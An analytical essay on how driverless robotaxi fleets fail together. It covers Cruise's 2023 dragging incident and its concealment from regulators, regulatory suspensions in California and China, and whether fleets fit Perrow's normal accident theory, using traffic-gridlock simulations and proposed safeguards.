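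Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the accident for the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging. Problems with the presenter's internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video. That afternoon the city's fire, police and transport officials watched it without interruptions. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it had.

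Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, even after its communications staff knew this was false.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That conclusion looks generous now, because Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

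### From suspension to closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. One of its two grounds was that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which made it harder for the DMV to judge in time whether the cars were safe.

The other concerned the car itself, whose behaviour the DMV treated as evidence about all of Cruise's cars. The car had been operating under Cruise's deployment permit, which covers service to the public, but the DMV was concerned that cars on Cruise's separate testing permit might "also lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner".

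Quinn Emanuel calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The order only partly supports this view. The ground concerning the car's behaviour would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything. Of the eight items the DMV wanted before it would consider reinstatement, only two concerned why Cruise had shared incomplete data and how it would avoid doing so again.

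The DMV had chosen a milder response in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. The defect was serious enough to justify a suspension in October, but the DMV might have settled for a smaller restriction if it had believed the company.

The order applied only in California and still let Cruise test cars there with people at the wheel. On 27 October, Cruise told NHTSA that it had paused driverless operations in all its markets, which included Arizona and Texas. It said that no new incident had prompted the pause and that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Stanford CIS objects to this wording because being trusted is different from being trustworthy. A halt meant to restore trust can end when opinion improves, even though a halt over a defect should last until somebody has shown that the repair works.

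Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report that Koopman cites in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

The long halt mattered more to Cruise than the official penalties. The company paid $112,500 in a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. It returned to some roads in 2024 with people at the wheel, but it never resumed its driverless service. On 10 December 2024, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, announced that it would stop funding robotaxis.

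GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It did not mention the accident, and might have given up anyway. But Cruise lost a year to the halt while Waymo kept growing, so the accident's effect is hard to separate from the reasons GM gave.

### Coupling through regulators and public trust

The second link between the cars is through regulators and public trust. One car's failure leads a regulator, the operator or the public to change what the other cars are allowed to do. This differs from a common cause, because without the accident the other Cruise cars would presumably have kept driving that autumn.

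By Perrow's signs, however, the link was loose at first. Twenty-two days passed between the accident and the suspension, compared with the two seconds a driver has in a pile-up. That driver has perhaps one option, while the DMV could have chosen a smaller fleet, lower speeds or a software repair with a deadline. On the last morning, Vogt was still on the phone asking the DMV's director for another solution.

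Once the DMV acted, Cruise could not run any of its driverless cars in California, because they all depended on permits that the DMV could suspend in a day and Cruise had no substitute for those permits. Passengers could still use several alternatives, including Waymo, whose cars kept running in San Francisco.

People also chose to suspend the other cars as a precaution because the cars were alike, not because the accident had damaged them. Suspended cars can finish their trips and drive to the depot, so they don't block traffic lanes. It makes more sense to call this a deliberate safety response than tight coupling in Perrow's sense, although it affected the company's business in much the same way.

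Even a deliberate suspension can cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose a regulator stopped Waymo's whole fleet over a defect that rarely hurt anyone. At the crash rates on Waymo's Safety Impact page, four million robotaxi miles a week would result in about 2.7 injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance, or 7.5 if they drove half as far because they made no empty trips. Each week of the halt would cause roughly 5 to 12 additional injury crashes. This argument does not apply to Cruise in 2023, since nobody had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers.

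Fleet-wide suspensions could also discourage openness, because a company has a reason to say as little as possible if reporting a problem with one car may stop a thousand. Some of Cruise's leaders feared more bad publicity, and their silence made the eventual reaction worse. Koopman argues that grounding the fleet voluntarily on 3 October might have given Cruise more credibility with its regulators. A regulator can strengthen the incentive to be open by treating companies that stop and report early more leniently than those it has to catch.

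### Grounding an aircraft type

Aviation authorities face the same decision when an aircraft crashes and hundreds of others share its design. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, two days after China did. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

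As with Cruise, the authorities inferred from a few failures that the rest of the fleet had the same defect, though none of these aircraft had affected another. Like Vogt, the FAA at first kept a fleet in service after one accident had exposed a shared weakness. The second MAX accident came less than five months after the first.

Aircraft groundings and the DMV's suspension differ mainly in what they cover. A grounding applies to a design, so it covers every airline that flies the type, including those with perfect records. The DMV's suspension applied to the company that held the permit. Suspending Cruise had the same effect as suspending its driving system, because the company ran its own software in its own cars. Pony.ai's driving system also runs in fleets that local partners manage, so if a regulator suspended one partner after an accident, cars with the same defect could keep operating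 under another company's name.

### China's freeze on new permits

The response to the Wuhan stoppage affected more companies than the DMV's order did, but it restricted cars already on the road less. The day after the stoppage, Baidu's customer service confirmed that all its robotaxis in the city had stopped taking bookings, FintecDaily reports. The authorities then suspended new permits for driverless cars, which also affected companies unconnected to Baidu.

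This last step is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to shared software, since Baidu's competitors write their own. Nobody had published the cause, and other companies' cars might also stop in a fast lane if they lost their connection. A regulator that did not yet know whether the whole industry shared the weakness had a reason to pause.

However, a freeze on new permits is an odd remedy for that risk. If the competitors' cars did have the weakness, those that already had permits could keep driving, and the freeze only limited how many more might join them. It was a reasonable way to allow time for an investigation, but it also held back companies whose cars might have had no defect.

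The freeze ended in stages. On 21 July Momenta, a separate developer of driving systems, announced a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) connects this licence with the end of the freeze. Shenzhen had recently revised its testing rules and now sorts its roads into tiers, according to *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (Gasgoo, 2026). On 23 July San Vicente reported that authorisations were in force again after several months.

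China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that the carmaker Xpeng received a licence in October to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. The industry regards this as the last major test before full commercial approval.

Baidu's return in Wuhan took longer. In August, riders reported that they could book cars in some outlying districts, though some waited a long time without getting one. In late November, the company was still only testing in the city. Other companies were getting permits again while Baidu, whose cars had failed, was largely shut out of its biggest market.

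The authorities lifted the permit freeze without publicly explaining what had gone wrong. They may know the cause and have checked other fleets for it, but outsiders can't tell whether they lifted the freeze because the risk had fallen or because enough time had passed.

### California's freeway order

The DMV's order against Waymo in November 2026 was much narrower. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them keep driving on other streets. The order took effect on 11 November, two days after three cars had entered closed lanes, according to the dates in Waymo's recall. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit.

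A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. He also cited the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. The DMV was therefore reacting to a failed correction as well as to the behavior of three cars. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its fix works.

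The DMV acted far faster than it had against Cruise, even though nobody had been hurt. It already knew about the earlier incidents, so it had fewer facts to establish. A narrow order is also easier to issue quickly, because a mistaken one does less damage.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been driving on freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. As in 2023, an operator extended a Californian restriction to states that had not asked for it. Cruise had halted all its driverless cars, whereas Waymo stopped using only the type of road where its software kept failing. Most of Waymo's 13 service areas were unaffected because the cars there had not been using freeways.

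This kind of restriction works only if the regulator knows where the trigger occurs. Keeping cars off freeways keeps them out of freeway work zones, but a pedestrian can end up under a car on any street, so the DMV could not have dealt with Cruise's defect by closing one type of road. It would have had to restrict what the cars did, for example by forbidding them to move after a collision without a person's approval. A regulator must understand the defect to write such a condition, and the DMV could hardly do that before it knew that the car had dragged someone.

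California's newer rules should make the DMV less reliant on what companies choose to volunteer in a meeting. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations describes regular reports of operating data and a formal power to request information about particular incidents, though the DMV will still need companies to answer honestly. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars enter an area closed by emergency officials may face permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

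The number of operators also affects how a regulator uses these powers. A California State Assembly paper with data up to November 2025 names Waymo as the only driverless-car company with a deployment permit in the state. If that is still true, suspending the permit would immediately halt all commercial driverless service in California. That is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions where they work, but it could also make the DMV hesitate to suspend the permit when a defect calls for stopping every car.

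## Whether a fleet counts as a complex, tightly coupled system

The argument for placing a driverless fleet beside nuclear plants on Perrow's chart has four premises:

1. A fleet is one system, not just many separate cars.
2. The interactions within it are complex.
3. Its parts are tightly coupled.
4. Its failure could be catastrophic.

If a fleet is a single complex, tightly coupled system, Perrow's theory implies that it will eventually have a system accident, however careful its operator is. How much that matters depends on how much harm such an accident could do.

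### Where the system ends

There is good reason to treat a fleet as one system, because one company runs all the services its cars share and can withdraw every car with one decision, as Cruise did in 2023. Privately owned cars of the same model also share code, but nobody dispatches them or can call them back to a depot.

But some links between the cars extend further than others. Waymo's remote staff serve every city, so they link its cars in San Francisco with those in Phoenix. A blocked junction affects only the vehicles nearby, including buses and other companies' cars. Several local companies manage fleets that use Pony.ai's driving system, and the San Francisco blackout involved a substation, traffic lights and fire engines that Waymo did not operate.

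A fleet is therefore a sensible unit for studying a faulty update, but a pile-up involves only part of a fleet and a blackout affects more than the fleet. The premise that a fleet is a complex, tightly coupled system is acceptable if the analyst specifies which link connects the cars, because the other premises may hold for some links but not others.

### Complex or only large

Four thousand copies of a car are no more complex than one. If they all misread traffic cones in the same way, the failure is large, but engineers can understand it as easily as a single car's mistake. Any extra complexity in a fleet must come from the services the cars share and how those services affect one another.

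There is some evidence that fleets have unexpected connections. In San Francisco, a surge in requests from the cars also slowed the hotline that was supposed to be the backup for stuck cars. Leveson explains that software makes such connections likely because, unlike mechanical linkages, it does not limit which parts of a system can affect each other. Engineers can add a connection as easily as leave it out, which she calls the "curse of flexibility". A few unexpected connections may be enough to make a system prone to system accidents. According to Piccard (2011), in *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, such a system might have 90 percent linear interactions instead of 99 percent.

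However, Perrow expected the people involved in a system accident to be generally unable to understand it for some critical period. The main problem in San Francisco, too many cars needing help from too few people, is familiar to call centres and was foreseeable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who said "This is not an edge case" and pointed out that California loses power all the time.

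Fleets contain complex interactions, but nobody has shown that either mass stoppage was a system accident. The Wuhan stoppage cannot be classified until Baidu or the authorities publish its cause.

### Common cause or coupling

The premise that a fleet is tightly coupled is the most disputed. Cars can fail from a common cause without being coupled. When seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on one day, they were no more tightly coupled than seven human drivers who misread the same sign. If shared software were the only link between the cars, the fleet would not be tightly coupled.

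A shared queue for remote help, by contrast, couples cars in Perrow's sense, because requests from some cars delay the answers to others. If 70 remote agents are all busy and each answer takes 30 seconds, every request ahead of a car adds about 0.4 seconds to its wait, so 300 extra requests add about two minutes. The delay is the same even if the other cars are in a different district and have nothing wrong with them.

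When some agents are free, the same request delays nobody. The cars are therefore loosely coupled on most days and become more tightly coupled when all the agents are busy. Perrow described a similar change in a story about a missed appointment, in which a loaned key and a bus strike turn out to be connected. "The system is suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*.

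How tightly a fleet is coupled depends on where its cars stop. One of Perrow's signs of tight coupling is a process that cannot wait, such as a chemical reaction. The cars in San Francisco did wait, which suggests loose coupling, because a queue acts as a buffer. This is a good argument when a car stops at the kerb, but not when it stops in a traffic lane with an ambulance behind it that cannot wait.

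Sharing a service need not create tight coupling. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 laboratory robots that learned from their pooled experience. During a run of about seven hours, the fleet had 19 fault events, or one every 22 minutes on average. After a typical event, the fleet completed 99 percent as many task attempts as before, and that figure never fell below 88 percent. Faults removed only 1.3 percent of the robots' working time.

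The researchers also calculated what would have happened under other designs, including one that restarts every robot after each fault event. With a ten-minute restart, such a fleet would have stood idle for up to 190 minutes, nearly half the run. The robots and the faults would have been the same, so the difference comes entirely from the coupling. But these faults were local, so the experiment does not show how an error in the robots' shared policy would have affected the fleet.

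The evidence supports a narrower premise than the original. A fleet is loosely coupled in normal operation, but it can become tightly coupled when particular services are overloaded or lost and the cars have to wait in traffic.

### How many stopped cars break up a city

A catastrophe in Perrow's sense would kill hundreds of people. The mass stoppages so far came nowhere near that, but the fleets were small compared with the traffic around them.

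Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, studied what would happen if someone disabled many connected cars in Manhattan at once. They began by simulating a three-lane road on which cars followed one another and changed lanes according to standard traffic models. After 100 seconds, they permanently stopped a random selection of the cars. They repeated this for many traffic densities and shares of disabled cars, and traffic came to a complete halt in about 85 percent of the runs.

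Whether traffic halted depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on how many other cars there were. A road closes when disabled cars happen to stand nearly side by side in every lane, so that nothing can pass between them. For a road with ℓ lanes and length L, the chance of this is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ),

where ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane and s is the shortest gap another car can weave through, which the researchers set at 14 metres. With 13 disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, a 100-metre block closes with a probability of about 40 percent if it has two lanes and 14 percent if it has three.

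The researchers then closed each street on a map of Manhattan at random, with the probability from the formula. To see whether the network had broken up, they compared its largest connected piece with the second largest. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, the two pieces were of similar size, so the network no longer reached across the city. Below 10 cars per kilometre, people could still get to nearly every hospital and fire station by road.

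The share of cars this represents depends on how busy the streets are. The paper gives about 30 percent for medium traffic. The other figures come from Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), an article about the study:

| Traffic | Share of cars stopped that would seriously delay emergency vehicles | Share that would break up the street network |
|---|---|---|
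| Rush hour | 10% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | About 30% |

The study's assumptions bias the result in both directions. They overstate the disruption because no disabled car reaches the kerb before it stops, and none is pushed or towed away afterwards. The formula also closes every single-lane street as soon as one car is disabled anywhere in the city, even if the street is empty. The model understates the disruption by leaving out traffic that backs up from a closed street into neighbouring ones.

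It also leaves out junctions. Vivek and colleagues justify this with a rough calculation that randomly placed cars would block only about one of Manhattan's roughly 10,000 junctions. But the cars in San Francisco were not randomly placed, because dark traffic lights had stopped many of them at junctions, where one car can hold up several streets. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (Elmegreen, 2024) simulated traffic in eight cities and found that gridlock generally began at junctions, even when there was plenty of free road elsewhere.

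### Newer simulations and today's fleets

Later work models the spread of congestion that earlier work left out. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) simulated a small grid of 80 one-lane roads. Blocking one road immediately affected about 6 percent of trips, and the jam then spread from road to road until the whole grid was full. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and Silverberg) found that even a small share of disabled cars causes serious gridlock if they stay in place long enough.

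Vivek used mobile-phone records of morning rush-hour trips in Boston. The busiest junction was on 10 percent of the fastest routes, and the top 5 percent of junctions were on almost 80 percent. The model predicts that if some of these junctions closed, stopped vehicles would fill half of the city's road space in two to four hours. But it assumes that drivers keep setting out at the rush-hour rate and want the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Real drivers would turn round or stay at home once they heard the news, so the actual time should be longer.

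These simulations suggest that today's fleets could block a district but probably not a city. If all of the roughly 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco stopped in traffic lanes at once, they could reach the critical density of 13 per kilometre on about 92 kilometres of lane, or 46 kilometres of two-lane street. In Manhattan, about 2,500 disabled cars left more than 95 percent of the streets open, but in one random run they closed over 70 percent of the streets in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

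A high share of driverless cars can also help. *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) simulated a junction where all the traffic lights fail. With only human drivers, the junction was gridlocked within 15 minutes, but there was no congestion when half the vehicles were robot cars trained to coordinate the traffic. The result assumes that the robot cars work properly during the power cut, which the driverless cars in San Francisco did not.

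### Cars that keep driving

A fault that makes cars drive badly can hurt people directly and much sooner than one that makes them stop. Suppose a faulty update causes 2,000 moving cars to ignore red lights. Each car meets one red light a minute, with a 1 in 50 chance of an injury crash each time, and the operator needs ten minutes to stop the fleet. The fault would cause about 370 injury crashes. In the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 20 of the 370 crashes would do so. Crashes at red lights may be worse than average, but even if all 20 were fatal, the death toll would probably be far below Perrow's hundreds.

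For the fault to kill 100 people, one in twenty of those cars would have to cause a death before the operator stopped them. That is hard to imagine on city streets, though less so on freeways. Most of Waymo's recalls involved faults that appear only in rare situations, and a fault like that would do far less harm than this hypothetical one.

The operator's obvious remedy for dangerous driving is to stop every car. A mass stoppage is usually better than dangerous driving, but an operator needs a plan for one even if it worries more about crashes. The cars also need somewhere to stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a review of incidents in which stopped driverless cars caused trouble, includes cars that blocked traffic after halting because of bad weather. It recommends that cars in difficulty pull over to a safe area before stopping.

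Cars that rely on data from one another could spread dangerous driving directly. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated connected cars that accelerate and brake partly based on messages from the vehicles ahead. They then fed false information to one car or a whole line of them. Such cars are coupled even if they have different owners and software. Today's robotaxis are less exposed because each does its own sensing.

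### Deliberate attacks

An attack on a fleet would be a deliberate common cause of failure. Estimates of how often independent faults coincide would not apply, because an attacker could wait for rush hour or pick the busiest junctions.

In the best-known precedent, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway in 2015. The driver, a journalist, had agreed to the test. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled the affected models for a software update. The demonstration involved a single car, but every vehicle with the same equipment had the weakness, as in Waymo's recalls. Nobody has carried out a comparable attack on a whole fleet, and Georgia Tech stresses that the Manhattan study does not estimate how likely one is.

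The study helps with planning for an attack because its results depend only on how many cars stop and where. The same measures would limit the damage from an attack, a faulty update or a lost connection.

### Earthquakes

A stoppage would most plausibly become a catastrophe if it happened during another disaster. The catastrophes Perrow describes require several conditions to coincide, and an earthquake could bring them about together by stopping the cars and injuring thousands of people.

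Philip Koopman called the San Francisco blackout a preview of what will happen in an earthquake. He and Cummings spoke to reporters within days, when Axios was reporting that experts suspected a loss of mobile service. Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests instead. Koopman and Cummings's concern applies whichever explanation is right, since an earthquake could easily cause both problems.

Koopman wants Waymo to hold disaster drills at its test facilities and invite city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Cummings wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

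It is impossible to say how many deaths a fleet's failure would cause after an earthquake, because fallen buildings and abandoned private cars would also block the streets, and an ambulance delayed by a robotaxi might have been late anyway. The premise that a fleet's failure could be catastrophic is weak for an ordinary evening but much more credible for a large fleet after an earthquake.

### Whether anyone can test Perrow's categories

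Some safety researchers would object to placing a fleet on Perrow's chart at all. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that it has little relevance for policy. In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, he lists it among the widely cited theories he considers problematic. The San Francisco blackout supports his complaint about definitions, since whether it was a system accident depends on how puzzling an interaction has to be to qualify.

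Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow's chart fits the accident record badly. Nuclear weapons are in the quadrant for complex, tightly coupled systems, yet none has detonated by accident in over 60 years. Mining is in a supposedly safer position and has always been dangerous. They think this is partly because Perrow compared systems with completely different hazards, and complexity alone doesn't make a bakery, for example, capable of blowing up a town.

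Perrow's answer to the point about accident rates was that "normal" never meant frequent, and that mining accidents were mostly component failures. This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If a fleet ran for twenty years without a system accident, a supporter could say that one had not happened yet.

Perrow also admitted that he might have judged some systems to be tightly coupled because they had many system accidents. It is easy to make the same mistake with robotaxis by inferring tight coupling from their failure during the San Francisco blackout and then using tight coupling to explain that failure.

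Leveson and colleagues suggest classifying systems by their actual design instead of by industry. For a fleet, an engineer could measure how long a car can drive without a server, how many requests staff can answer in a minute and how many a blackout would produce. These figures are available before any accident, so researchers could use them to test whether tightly coupled fleets have more mass stoppages. They might also show that two companies' fleets belong in different quadrants. Companies currently keep most of these figures secret.

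### Can a careful operator prevent system accidents?

High-reliability theory gives a more optimistic answer than Perrow does. Its supporters studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations look for early signs of trouble, learn from near misses and let people with expertise make decisions. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that someone could check an organisation for these habits before it has a serious failure, which would be useful to a regulator.

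The theory supports a plausible criticism of Waymo. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but a company looking for early signs of trouble might have calculated how a larger power cut would affect the queue.

But robotaxi operators differ from the organisations in these studies. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that those organisations had almost complete knowledge of a technology that hardly changed. Air traffic control had stayed almost the same for 30 years, while Waymo replaces its driving software several times a year. Dulac and colleagues also argue that the organisations were not complex and tightly coupled, so their good records do not refute Perrow.

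Letting each robotaxi stop whenever it is unsure is like a rule cited in this debate, which lets even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier abort a landing. The carrier's rule works because the sky around the ship is fairly empty, so the pilot can almost always fly around safely and try again. At a busy airport, Leveson and colleagues note, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, letting robotaxis stop works when the streets have room for the stopped cars, but not when hundreds of them stop together.

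Perrow thought that organisations running complex, tightly coupled systems faced an unsolvable dilemma. Tight coupling requires central control because everything happens quickly, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem. A fleet may be able to avoid part of this dilemma, because the operator can tell every car that there is a blackout and each car can still decide how to cross its own junction. This depends on the message reaching the cars, which may be difficult after an earthquake.

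Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic about engineering, because he concentrated on backup equipment, which adds complexity, and paid little attention to simpler designs or to limiting damage. Shipbuilders, for example, provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. For a robotaxi, the equivalent might be a simple way for firefighters to move the car, whatever had made it stop.

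### Perrow's policy rule

Perrow did not want society to abandon every complex, tightly coupled system. Piccard describes his rule as a second chart, which compares a technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of its alternatives:

- **Abandon:** the potential for catastrophe is high and alternatives are cheap. Perrow put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- **Restrict:** the potential is lower or alternatives cost more, as with some marine transport and DNA research.
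- **Tolerate and improve:** the potential is low, alternatives are expensive, or both. His examples include chemical plants, mining, air traffic control and highway safety.

The potential for catastrophe includes component failures as well as system accidents. This makes the rule useful even if nobody can agree on how to classify the San Francisco blackout. Applied to driverless cars, it gives different results at different scales:

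| | Potential for catastrophe | Main alternative | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driverless car | Very low | A human driver, with more injury crashes | Tolerate and improve |
| Today's fleets | Low, but higher in a disaster | Human drivers and public transport | Tolerate and improve |
| A city where most cars share one system | High | Several independent systems | Restrict |

The category where Perrow put highway safety fits a single driverless car well. Today's fleets belong there too, because replacing them with human drivers would do more harm. Human drivers have several times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo, and the fleets' mass stoppages have done much less harm than those extra crashes would.

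If most cars in a city shared one system, a single fault could stop far more than the 20 to 30 percent that broke up Manhattan's street network in the simulation. The city could avoid this by using several systems that do not fail together, which would be much cheaper than going back to human drivers. So the rule supports restricting the use of one shared system, but not driverless driving in general.

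As people sell their cars and stop learning to drive, however, the alternatives become more expensive, so the rule moves the technology towards "tolerate" just as a failure becomes more dangerous. It would be sensible to set limits while a city still has other ways to get around.

### Measures that loosen the links

A cap on fleet size limits how many cars can stop at once. *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a similar recommendation from Perrow's later work to "reduce the size of the targets". But a cap also leads to more ordinary crashes. At the average mileage of early 2026, 1,000 Waymos drive about 69 million miles a year. If people did that driving instead, there would be roughly 85 to 215 more injury crashes a year, depending on how many of the miles were empty trips that people would not need to make.

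Koopman and Cummings propose additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal. This is better than a fixed cap because it lets a company keep growing if it can handle a large failure. The threshold should count all cars that share a driving system, since a developer could otherwise avoid the requirements by working through several local operators.

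Regional separation would give each area its own servers, staff and update schedule. Air traffic control is similarly divided into sectors with limited, controlled connections, and Leveson and colleagues attribute its safety largely to this division. For a robotaxi operator, separation would confine the effects of a server failure to the city where it occurred.

Mixing the networks within each city would protect individual cities better than giving each city its own. Suppose an operator has 20,000 cars spread evenly over ten cities and divides them among ten networks. One failure stops 2,000 cars in one city if each city has its own network, but only 200 in each city if every city's cars are split evenly among all ten, and tow trucks could probably handle 200. Vivek and colleagues estimate that with 20 separate networks, each serving 5 percent of a city's connected cars, an attack on one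 would have less than a 10 percent chance of breaking up the street network.

Separating the staff by city would require many more agents to provide the same service. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate how many callers will have to wait, assuming that the calls are independent. If 70 agents, of whom 50 are busy on average, serve ten cities together, about 1 request in 200 has to wait. If each city has its own seven agents, about 1 in 3 does. Each city would need 12 agents, or 120 in total, to restore roughly the original service. It would be cheaper to keep one pool but limit how many agents a single city can occupy during an emergency.

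Spare staff are useful only if the operator plans for the right event. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. He assumed a car needs help once every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep less than one person busy, but Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of that size. Companies evidently use remote staff for much more than the estimate accounted for.

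The bigger problem is that a blackout makes many cars request help at the same time. If 829 cars each need a 30-second answer after every three minutes of driving, the operator needs 118 agents to avoid a queue, and 5,000 cars would require over 700. An operator is unlikely to keep that many agents on standby for a rare emergency, so it also has to reduce the number of questions and make the cars leave the traffic lane before asking.

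Using several suppliers of driving systems would limit the damage from a fault in any one of them. Vivek and colleagues calculate that disabling the cars of one manufacturer with a 10 percent share would have a more than 40 percent chance of disrupting all of Manhattan at rush hour. Disabling the cars of two such manufacturers would raise the chance above 95 percent. If driverless cars made up 60 percent of a city's traffic and each system were limited to 5 percent of all traffic, the city would need 12 suppliers. No market is likely to support that many, so a realistic limit would have to be higher.

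Different systems can still share weaknesses, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. Cars from different companies can also affect one another in traffic in ways that neither company has tested. Bianchi and colleagues expect AI systems to become more tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly. Having twelve suppliers would not help much if all their cars depended on the same mobile network, or if a power cut made them all stop at the same dark junctions.
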